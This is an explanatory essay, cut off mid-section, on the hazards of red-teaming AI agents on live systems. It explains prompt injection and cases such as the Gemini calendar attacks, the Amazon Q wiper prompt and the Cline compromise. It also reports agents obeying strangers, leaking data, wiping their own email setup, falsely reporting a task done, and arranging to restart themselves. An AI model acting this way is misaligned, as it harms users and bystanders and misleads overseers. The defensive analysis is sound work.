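# The hazards of attack-testing AI agents on live systems

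## What attacking a live AI agent on purpose involves

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write and run code, and handle purchases. An agent acts on what it reads, so anyone who can put text in front of it may be able to make it act wrongly. Security staff, hired specialists and independent researchers therefore attack agents to find the flaws before criminals do. A probe is one such attempt to make a system misbehave in order to learn whether it will.

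Testers can attack a test copy of the system (staging), which has no real users, data or outside connections, or the live system (production), which real users rely on and which handles real data and money. An attack that would only leave a log entry in staging can send a real email, pay out real money or delete a real record in production, and that record may belong to someone who doesn't know about the test.

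### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines one simply as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from a total of five countries, lists the usual parts: a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory, planning routines, and the permissions that determine what the agent may access.

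The example throughout is a retailer's support agent. It reads customers' email, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to $200, sends replies, and keeps notes between conversations.

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Most of these models keep nothing from one exchange to the next by default, according to Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, so ordinary software around the model, called the harness, has to give it all the information it needs each time. Suppose a customer emails a retailer to say that a lamp arrived broken. The harness combines the retailer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, any saved notes about the customer, and the email into one text. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to a connected program, in this case to look up the order. The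 harness passes the request on, adds the database's answer to the text, and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a tool call for a $35 refund, which the payment program pays. Two more tool calls send the customer a reply and save a note about the refund, and no person has approved any of these steps.

Two kinds of limit apply to that refund. The retailer instructs the model to refund only damaged or late goods, and the model usually complies, but those instructions are text like everything else in its input. The payment program enforces the $200 cap and rejects any larger amount, whatever the model outputs. A tester mostly wants to know what happens when the model breaks the written rule and only the cap limits the refund.

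### Why text can steer an agent

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction, although the recruiter meant the CV as data.

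Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by enforcing the separation between commands and data, which a database handles differently. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives both instructions and data as text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer.

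The injection is direct when a user types it to the agent, and indirect when the agent retrieves it in a web page, document or tool result. The support agent is exposed to both, because a customer can deliberately type an injection or unknowingly forward a message in which someone else has hidden one.

How often injection works depends heavily on the model and the setting. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) contains 215 scenarios involving 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. Attacks on eight models with no added guard succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 5 are far lower. According to the technology news site The Decoder, no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. It also reported that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

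The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a good model with good safeguards is now hard to attack successfully. Even so, a support inbox takes mail from anyone, and an attacker who has failed 15 times can send a sixteenth email. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, reports a growing view that defenders can contain the problem but probably not eliminate it, and cites this as the reason companies and researchers keep measuring how hard an injection is to achieve.

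### From bad text to bad actions

A successful injection against a chatbot that only talks produces misleading or offensive text, which someone still has to believe or act on. The same attack on an agent can run code, leak data or do something irreversible, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft has since patched it.

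David C's rule of thumb for estimating the damage is to imagine giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. At the retailer, the attacker could then issue refunds, look up orders and send email from the company's own address. The damage depends heavily on the exact permissions. An injection can reach every customer's purchases if the order database returns any order by number, but not if it returns only the sender's own orders. Similarly, a $200 cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds.

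OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses nearly the same example. A human support worker who can give refunds will sometimes believe a customer's lie, so a sensible employer limits how much any one worker can give away. OpenAI recommends limiting agents in the same way. The five countries' agencies are even more cautious and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably already excludes a support agent that can issue refunds.

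### Three activities that share a name

Security people call a group that imitates attackers a red team. "Red teaming" in AI now covers three activities with rather different risks.

In one kind of test, researchers target the deployed agent itself. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Several researchers soon showed that they could manipulate the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, Fortune reported.

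Another is using an AI agent to probe other systems. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had several agents and ten human professionals test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and outscored nine of the ten humans. The university had agreed to the test. Its policy forbade destructive actions and gave testers a safe harbor, a promise not to punish those who kept to its conditions. One researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network. No agent went outside the scope, which is the list of systems a tester may touch and actions a tester may take.

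The remaining activity is evaluating a model that is not on sale, or not on sale in that form, to learn what it could do if misused. The evaluation tests the model's abilities, and any outside system the model touches is supposed to be part of the test setup, but this isn't always the case. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a July 2026 hacking exercise in which the institute had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, though the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

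Probing deployed agents is the main subject here. Agents used as attackers, and evaluations of unreleased models, appear where they show how a test does harm, since an email that should not have gone out gets sent in much the same way in all three cases.

### The parties, and who does the testing

| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The person, firm or AI agent that carries out a probe | A specialist whom the retailer hires |
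| Developer | The company that makes the AI model | The AI company whose model the retailer rents |
| Deployer | The organization that builds the model into a service and runs it | The retailer |
| Tool provider | The company behind a program that the agent calls | The payment and email companies |
| User | The person who gives the agent its requests | A customer who writes in |
| Bystander | Anyone a test can affect who neither runs it nor agreed to it | Another customer, whose order a probe exposes |

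One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of Atlas, and can change both the model and the product around it. The retailer can rewrite its instructions and tighten permissions, but it cannot retrain a model it rents.

Bystanders are easy to overlook because they appear nowhere in the test's design. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026, with no attacker involved, in which a user's AI assistant set out to book a gym class and removed another customer from the waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. A probe that triggers the wrong tool call can also affect someone who, like that customer, has no dealings with the agent.

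Developers' own teams do much of the testing and increasingly automate it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains language models to attack its Atlas agent, then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. Outside firms also test agents, using people who did not build the product and have less reason to be lenient.

Bounty hunters earn a reward for each valid finding. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public program that covers hijacked agents (OpenAI, 2026). A reported hijack has to work at least half the time, and anyone who tests an agent's connections to outside tools has to respect the terms of the companies that provide those tools. Journalists also probe agents, usually to check whether the product customers get matches the company's assurances.

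Academics want general knowledge more than a fix for one product, and many of them avoid live systems. A typical example is *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which presents an automated attacker called PIMiner. According to its ethics statement, the experiments used only public benchmarks and involved no real users or private data. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents under more realistic conditions. They set up working agents with email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own isolated machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems.

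Conventional security testers have long worked under rules of engagement, the written terms of a test. AI testing is short of such formal procedures, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional security teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the tester and the system's owner agree on goals and terms before testing starts. Papers can leave out steps that people took, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

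### One harmless probe, step by step

The retailer hires a tester to answer a narrow question: can text in a customer's email change what the support agent writes back?

1. They agree in writing on the scope, which is one mailbox, one customer account and one afternoon. An engineer at the retailer will watch the agent's log and can switch the agent off.
2. The tester opens an account and buys a $12 mug. Every record that the probe ought to touch now belongs to the tester.
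3. The tester emails an ordinary question about delivery. The agent looks up the order and answers, which shows what normal behavior looks like.
4. The tester sends the question again with one added sentence, which asks for a certain nonsense word in the reply. The word triggers nothing in any of the retailer's systems. The email asks for no money, no data and no change to a record.
5. The harness feeds the email to the model, and the agent looks up the mug and replies. If the word is in the reply, the agent has taken an instruction from a customer's text. If the word is missing, this wording failed this time.
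6. The tester repeats the email nine times, because a model's output varies from run to run. One attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked in half of the trials, so a single failure would have proved little.
7. The engineer checks the log for anything beyond lookups of the mug order and replies to the tester's address. The agent's own account of its actions won't do for this: Shapira and colleagues saw agents report a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. The engineer also reads the agent's saved notes and deletes any that mention the nonsense word, so that it can't surface in a later conversation.

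Suppose the word appears in seven out of ten replies. The retailer then knows that a customer's text can steer the agent's replies, but not whether it can steer the agent's use of the refund tool, because a model may comply with a request for a silly word and still refuse one for money. To find out on the live system, the tester would have to ask for a refund, and the payment program might pay it.

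## When a test reveals a flaw and when it does harm

Asking the support agent for a refund need not hurt anyone. Suppose the retailer has agreed to the test, the tester asks for one cent, and the agent pays it. The retailer now knows that a customer's email can get the agent to pay out money, and the tester can return the cent. If the tester instead asks for a stranger's order and the agent supplies it, the retailer learns something just as useful, but the tester has read the purchases of someone who knew nothing about the test.

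### Four questions

A tester can sort most cases with four questions, provided they ask them before the probe runs:

1. Will the probe have effects outside the tester's own accounts?
2. Can anyone undo those effects?
3. Can the tester limit how far they reach?
4. Have the people affected agreed to them?

A probe is a demonstration if the tester has good reason to expect that it will affect only the tester's own accounts and people who have agreed to those effects. A probe does harm if it leaves anyone else worse off, for example by costing them money or exposing their private information. Some probes are neither, because the tester had no good reason to think them safe but, by luck, they harmed nobody.

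Limiting how far a test's effects can spread matters more than being able to undo them. A tester who permanently ruins their own test account has hurt nobody, but a customer whose order disappears for an hour has a fair complaint even if an engineer restores it. Reversibility mainly gives the tester room for mistakes. The other answers depend on knowing how far the effects can spread. A tester who can't say where an agent's messages might go can't promise that they will stay in one mailbox, and doesn't know whom to ask for agreement.

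### Proving a flaw with the least exploitation

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers had a norm of exploiting a flaw only as far as needed to show that it was there. A proof of concept is the smallest demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw.

Many organizations have written the norm into their published policies for outside testers. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency offers to other federal agencies, requires testers to stop as soon as they confirm a flaw or come across sensitive data, report it immediately, and not share the data with anyone else. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from a US center that coordinates reports of software flaws, adds that testers should use their own test accounts or accounts whose holders have explicitly agreed.

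Microsoft applies the norm to AI services too. In its *Security Testing Rules of Engagement*, the company encourages researchers to try to get past the restrictions in an AI system's standing instructions, but prohibits them from using a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept. Under an older set of Microsoft rules, for example, a researcher may prove that a database flaw gives them administrator access, but may not go on to run system commands.

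The policies are less clear about other people's data. CERT/CC's template forbids testers to copy any data out of a system, yet it lets them look at data if they can't prove the flaw any other way. The US Department of Justice's guidance for organizations that write such policies similarly suggests that testers may view sensitive information as far as needed to identify a flaw, but may not keep it.

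Testing an agent can take several attempts because a single failure proves little, so it makes more sense to limit exploitation by minimizing what each attempt can do. Some tests need more than the mildest possible request. To test the refund tool, for example, the tester has to ask for money, but can ask for just one cent.

### Five probes of the support agent

In each of these probes, the retailer has agreed to the test and its other customers know nothing about it.

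| Probe | Effect outside the tester's accounts | Can anyone undo it? | Can the tester limit it? | Did those affected agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-cent refund to the tester | The retailer loses a cent | Yes, the tester repays it | Yes, the payment program caps each refund | Yes |
| Reading one stranger's order | The stranger loses some privacy | No | Yes, if the agent returns only that order | No |
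| Reading a thousand orders | A thousand strangers lose some privacy | No | Only by stopping early | No |
| A note left in shared memory | Later customers may get wrong replies | The note, but not the replies | Not while customers keep writing | No |
| A message to a real customer | The customer reads it and may act on it | No | Partly, because the tester can't control what the customer does | No |

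Although the refund is a demonstration, the retailer should approve the most it could lose. Each refund is capped at $200, so ten attempts could cost it $2,000. A tester who tries this without the retailer's agreement is taking its money, even if they mean to give it back.

Reading a stranger's order does harm, though usually not much, and the tester can nearly always avoid it. They can open two accounts, buy a mug with each, and use one account to ask the agent about the other's order. If the agent gives the details, it has failed to keep customers' data separate, and the test has exposed only the tester's own data. Microsoft recommends this method for testing whether one account can reach another's data. If a stranger's order turns up anyway, the tester should stop, report it and delete their copy.

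Two test accounts can reveal the flaw but can't show that it affects everyone. Once the retailer knows about the flaw, it can check that for itself by looking at what its order database lets the agent retrieve, so the tester doesn't need to retrieve a thousand orders.

A case from June 2025 shows how little data a tester needs to establish the scale of a problem. Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined a hiring chatbot used by most McDonald's franchisees. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, they describe how a test account with a very weak password let them retrieve other applicants' records. Their own test application was numbered about 64 million, and from this they evidently inferred how many records the flaw exposed. Paradox (2025), the chatbot's maker, says in *Responsible Security Update* that the pair downloaded seven records to validate the finding, and that five contained people's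 names and contact details. The company also says that most of the exposed records contained no personal information.

Carroll and Curry opened only seven of the 64 million records, but that was possibly still more than they needed to prove the flaw. They had begun by applying for a real job at their local restaurant. If they could have found the number of that application, opening it from the test account would have proved the same flaw without exposing anyone else's data.

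Henk Krol, a Dutch member of parliament, used a login that a patient had overheard at a medical laboratory to download several people's files and expose poor security. In 2013 a Dutch court accepted that this served the public interest but fined him €750, according to The Register's *Dutch MP must cough €750 for hacking into medical lab* (2013). Techdirt's *Dutch Parliament Member Fined For Hacking* (2013) reported the court's objections that Krol had viewed and printed more files than necessary and had gone to the press at about the same time as he told the laboratory.

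A false note in shared memory can keep doing harm after the test ends. Suppose the support agent consults a shared file of notes for every customer, and the tester's injection adds a false one about the returns policy. The note will affect replies until someone deletes it, and by then the agent may have turned down valid returns from customers whom the tester can't identify. To test this safely, the retailer would have to give the tester a separate memory or pause the agent for everyone else.

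A message to a real customer affects just one person, but nobody can unsend it. How much harm it does depends on the content. A nonsense word wastes a few seconds, but a false notice that an order has been canceled might lead the customer to buy the item again elsewhere. The tester could learn just as much by sending the message to a second email address of their own.

### The Gemini calendar study

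In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the live version of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, with themselves as the victims. They hid injections in ordinary items such as the titles of calendar invitations. When the account's owner asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini read the title and later acted on the injected instructions. The researchers used this to open the windows in an apartment, switch on the boiler and the lights, and delete a calendar event. They also started a Zoom video stream from the victim's phone and sent meeting titles to an outside server.

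The paper covers 14 attack scenarios and rates 73% of them as a high to critical risk to users, although its list puts ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. The ratings are high partly because an attacker needed little more than the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop.

The researchers ran all the experiments on their own Gemini accounts to keep the consequences within their own digital and physical surroundings. They could agree to having their windows opened because the risk was theirs. A small concern is other people's data, since an inbox contains messages from people who did not agree to the tests. One test leaked the subject line of an email whose sender the paper masks.

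The study also has a useful scale for how reversible an effect is. An effect on someone's daily life is minor if they can easily reverse it, severe if reversing it takes significant effort, and critical if they lose a capability altogether, such as control of an account. Opening a window is minor on this scale because the owner can close it. But Nassi and colleagues rated the same attack as severe for safety, since a burglar could climb in first, and critical for privacy. A tester therefore has to ask whether anyone can undo the consequences as well as the action.

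The researchers also held back when an attack would have reached other people. They described a worm that attackers could build, a self-copying program that would steal the contacts from one inbox and email itself to them, but they did not build it. The first copy it sent would have gone outside their own accounts, and they could not have limited its spread after that.

Under a strict reading of the least-exploitation norm, the study did more than it had to. The lights, boiler and windows all depend on the same home-control tool, so after the lights, the boiler and windows proved little new technically. They probably did more to persuade people, and Nassi and colleagues openly wanted to change an industry view that such attacks pose little risk. Since the norm exists mainly to protect others, it seems reasonable to apply it less strictly when testers put only themselves at risk.

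The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to fix them. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had the attacks on video. But it also thanked them and made Gemini ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. The paper came out in August, after Google had deployed its defenses.

### The Amazon Q case

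Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On July 13, 2025, someone planted a prompt in the extension's public source code that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly included the prompt in version 1.84.0, released on July 17, and replaced that version about 31 hours later, according to Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The extension had more than 964,000 installs in all, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), but that figure doesn't show how many people received the bad version.

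According to the *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, an access token with excessive permissions let the intruder add the code. It reached users, but a syntax error in the code kept it from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The security firm Wiz gives a slightly different account in *CodeBreach*, which reports that the planted code did run on users' machines and then failed because of a typo.

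A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the wiper, a program that erases data, was "designed to be defective". They said they intended it as a warning about Amazon's security and a test of whether the company would admit the problem. The test had some success, because Amazon had quietly replaced the extension by July 19 but did not publish its security notice until July 23, after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* had appeared.

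There is some reason to believe the person. They say they had enough access to do far more damage, and 404 Media judged the actual risk of wiping to be low. But Zenity Labs found that the planted code loaded only in versions built for release, apparently to avoid detection in Amazon's tests. Earlier the same day, an account involved in the attack had posted an angry complaint about Q. The person also claimed to have gained access through a code submission, but Zenity Labs searched public records and found no trace of it.

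Even if the person was telling the truth, this was not a demonstration, because the code went to the computers of strangers who had not agreed to receive it. A deliberate mistake is also a poor safeguard, because someone maintaining the code or a copy of it might correct the mistake without realizing what the code was for. Amazon told users to update copies and derivative versions too, so stray copies were a real risk. The destructive prompt was unnecessary, since a harmless line of text would have proved that an outsider could change what Amazon released.

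If the mistake was an accident, only luck kept customers from losing data. Luck can reduce the harm an act does, and it may be fair to blame the person less as a result. But it can't make the act a demonstration, because that depends on what the tester had good reason to expect beforehand, and nobody can count on a typo they haven't noticed. Nor is the act a demonstration because it revealed a serious flaw, since successful crimes often do that too.

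Other researchers reported similar weaknesses to Amazon without sending anything to users. According to AWS (2025), a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness behind the Q incident through coordinated disclosure, telling the company privately first. In August 2025, Wiz found a related weakness in four other Amazon code repositories. Its researchers took control of one repository, then stopped and reported the weakness. That repository holds a library that Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments. Amazon's notice about the case, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), confirms that the researchers introduced no bad code and affected no customers.

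Wiz arguably exploited the flaw more than necessary. After obtaining a working credential, its researchers used it to make themselves administrators, which Microsoft's rules would probably forbid. But Amazon could reverse that step by removing one account and canceling the credential, and no user's software changed.

### The objection that every test carries some risk

Someone could object that the line between revealing a flaw and doing harm is artificial, because exposing a flaw always creates some risk. Any probe of a live system might go wrong, a report can leak before the company has fixed the problem, and a published attack can help criminals target other products. Nassi and colleagues printed the wording of their injections, which others could try to adapt for another assistant. Leaving a flaw alone is risky too. The McDonald's applicants hadn't agreed to have their details protected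 by a weak password, and a criminal who guessed it would have read more than seven records.

Even so, the amount of risk varies greatly. Carroll and Curry saw five people's contact details, whereas the Amazon prompt could have erased the work of everyone who installed one version of a popular tool. It also matters who chose the risk. Nassi and colleagues chose it for themselves, in their own home. Amazon's users had accepted the ordinary chance that the company would make mistakes, but they had not agreed to let a stranger test its security on their files.

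This reply doesn't make every case easy. The five applicants hadn't agreed to anything, so by the definition above Carroll and Curry harmed them slightly. The test was probably still worth it, given how many other people the flaw exposed and how quickly the company fixed it. A probe that does harm can be justified if what it could reveal outweighs the likely damage. That damage can be hard to predict when the target is an agent. For example, when Nassi and colleagues had Gemini delete a calendar event, they let Gemini pick which one.

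## How a test on a live agent can do damage

A tester chooses the words of a probe, but the model's output determines which tool calls follow, and the connected programs run those calls because nothing marks them as a test. The retailer's payment program checks the size of a refund but not the reason for it, so it pays a tester just as it would pay a customer with a broken lamp.

During a test, the agent may do something that nobody can undo, reveal real people's data, or save an instruction that takes effect after the test is over. The effects can spread to other agents and to software that strangers install. A test can also use up money and capacity that customers need. Somebody else may get hold of the attack and use it, even if the tester was careful in every other way.

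### The laboratory in *Agents of Chaos*

Several of these things happened in the two-week study in which researchers tried to break working agents. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat, files and scheduled tasks. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents were on day and night, and each could run commands on its machine without restriction and rewrite its own standing instructions.

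Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it, but many of the attacks came from other people. The twenty participants wrote to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord. They tried impersonation, false urgency, hidden instructions and requests meant to waste resources. The paper reports at least ten significant security breaches. It describes eleven cases in detail and five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

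The researchers were looking for individual failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents had much looser permissions than a sensible company would give them, and the software was buggy. The study is therefore good evidence of how a probe can go wrong, but little evidence of how often one would go wrong at the retailer.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent that lacks the right tool for a request may use a more drastic one. One participant emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, the participant asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under further pressure, it suggested resetting its entire email setup. The participant approved, then confirmed when Ash asked again, and Ash wiped the setup. Ash's owner had to reinstall it by hand.

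Ash asked for confirmation twice, which is a common safeguard, but it asked the tester instead of the owner, who was the one with something to lose. The reset also failed to remove the email. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

Here the owner was part of the study and lost only some time. At the retailer, a tester might ask the support agent to remove one test order when the agent's only suitable tool removes a whole day's orders, so even a mild request can do a lot of damage. Before the test, the retailer should find out the most drastic thing each tool can do.

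### Exposure of real data

An agent can usually reach more data than the person writing to it is entitled to see. If a tester's request is vague, the agent may fetch other people's records and send them to the tester in its reply. Copies may then exist in the agent's log, the tester's mailbox and the systems of the company that runs the model, so the records may remain even after the tester deletes one copy.

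In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a participant who did not own Ash told it that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the participant. It then gave the full text of nine unrelated emails.

For a different test, the researchers invented an owner called Danny and put fictional personal details in his mailbox, including a Social Security number and a bank account. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when a participant asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number still in it. This revealed a similar flaw without exposing a real person's details.

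### Instructions that outlast the test

A single successful test injection could change an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions as well as plant a false note in its memory, because the agent can edit the instruction files that the model receives at every turn. OpenClaw also wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist, so a planted task could run without anyone writing to the agent. However, this scheduling often failed during the study.

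Agents can also leave behind changes that nobody asked for. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a contained experiment in which agents broke into machines on a test network and copied themselves from one to another. In two runs, the agent arranged for its copy to restart if someone stopped it. Neither the instructions nor the scoring called for this, and the researchers had to remove the arrangements themselves. After a live test, someone therefore has to compare the system with its state before the test, because reversing only the actions that the tester requested could leave such changes in place.

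### Spread to other agents and software

One agent's output is often another agent's input. Suppose the retailer's support agent passes complaints to a second agent that orders replacement stock. If the support agent copies an injection into a complaint, the injection reaches the second agent from inside the company, where there may be fewer checks.

Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices pass between agents, and news of one test spread outside the laboratory. The day after the email reset, Ash's owner asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash published its version on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. No harm came of this, but Ash could have posted about a real person's secret.

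The tester's own tools can also spread the damage, because a testing agent reads whatever the target sends back. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found recurring weaknesses in such tools. It reports that a hostile target could take over a testing agent and use its machine to attack unrelated organizations, to which the tester would look like the attacker.

Software updates can spread an effect even faster. Many computers install new versions of a program automatically, so anyone who can publish a false version can reach everyone who updates. Companies now use agents inside the systems that build and publish software, so a flaw in one agent can become a flaw in a product used by millions.

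### Load and cost

A probe that sends an agent into a loop can become expensive, even with discounts for repeated text. Someone pays each time the model runs, and the harness feeds back the whole text so far at every step, so a long run costs far more than several short ones. If each step adds 1,000 words, the model reads 55,000 words in total over ten steps and about five million over a hundred.

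Shapira and colleagues tried to cause such loops, for example by having agents relay each other's messages. They report uncontrolled use of resources and cases in which they overloaded a service until it stopped working.

The retailer's customers might notice the problem before its accountants do. The email company may block an account that sends too many messages, and the AI company may limit requests, so real complaints wait while the agent is busy with the tester. A spending cap protects the budget, but once the tester has used it up, the agent stops for everyone.

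### Why repeated attempts add up

Because an agent's behavior varies, a tester may try the same attack 50 times. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of an unintended effect outside the tester's accounts, and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt then has a 98% chance of causing no such effect. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts causes one is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. On average, 50 attempts cause one unintended effect.

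The 2% rate per attempt is an assumption. The rate should be much lower for a careful probe of an agent with narrow permissions, and at 0.2% the chance over 50 attempts falls to about 10%. The rate can also be higher, as in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, where about 8% of runs included unsanctioned action against outsiders.

Attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the retailer has set up the test mailbox wrongly, so that every reply goes to a real customer. Fifty attempts then have only a 2% chance of causing harm, but if they do, the customer gets 50 emails. Checking the log after each attempt can't prevent the first unintended effect, but it lets the tester stop before the second, whether or not the attempts are independent.

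Rare flaws are especially risky to measure because they take many attempts. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 2% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 149 times in a row. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of affecting something outside the test, the chance of at least one such effect is 95%. Measuring a low success rate more precisely takes even more attempts, which makes the test harder to justify on a live system.

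### How an attack leaks: the Cline case

An attack can leak before anyone publishes it, if other people are able to watch the test.

Cline is an AI coding tool with about five million installs. Its developers keep the code in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. In December 2025 they added an AI agent to sort incoming issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an injection in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's code. An attacker could then try to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions.

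Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own account with the AI provider, and the agent ran his code in every attempt. He based his description of the remaining steps on Cline's public configuration and his knowledge of similar attacks. Nothing in his account suggests that he attacked Cline's live repository.

He reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. He tried several more times to contact the company but got no useful reply beyond a ticket number. He published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within about half an hour. Eight days later, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline.

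Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) uses an archive of GitHub activity to show that the attack began before Khan's disclosure, so the disclosure did not give the attacker the idea. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but that is true only of the attack's final step.

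| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the agent to its repository |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| January 2 | Khan's test issues are visible on his public copy |
| January 28 | Another account attacks Cline's real repository |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release process shows signs of tampering |
| February 9 | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the agent |
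| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
| February 11 | Cline says that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17 | Someone publishes the unauthorized version |

Khan confirmed to Bargury that his copy had been public "until recently". The attacker's issue on the real repository closely resembled Khan's tests and reused an invented name from them. Bargury infers that the attacker probably found the attack by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. This is likely but unproven. The attacker might have found Cline's flaw anyway, because other researchers had already published the general weakness and the same account had attacked automation at another company, New Relic, the day before.

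Cline made the outcome much worse. It left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days, and when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one working. Khan had passed on the anonymous warning, but Cline assured him the old tokens were no longer valid. It admitted the mistake after the unauthorized version appeared.

That version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking and made no other change to Cline's command-line tool. The editor extension that most users have was unaffected. Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database (2026).

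The number of machines compromised in the case is unknown, but it is probably lower than 4,000. Accounts often give that figure, as in grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but it appears to come from a count of downloads, which Particle's *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts at roughly 4,000. One automated build system can download a package many times, and a security scanner may download it without installing it. Particle also mentions that Microsoft noticed a rise in OpenClaw installs, so the release did reach some real users.

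Partly because OpenClaw is legitimate software, Bargury thinks the attacker was a bounty hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. Even so, neither the release nor the Amazon Q prompt was a demonstration.

Khan's own tests did no known damage, but someone else did cause damage, probably using the test copy he had left where others could read it. Publishing the details seems to have helped Cline's users on balance, since the attack had already begun and the flaw was still unfixed. But it also gave instructions to anyone looking for another project with the same setup.

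### hackerbot-claw and the attacks on Trivy

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of public software projects. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) explains in *hackerbot-claw* that the account looked for projects whose badly configured automation would run an outsider's code with the project's own permissions. It then proposed changes to those projects, and many of the changes looked trivial.

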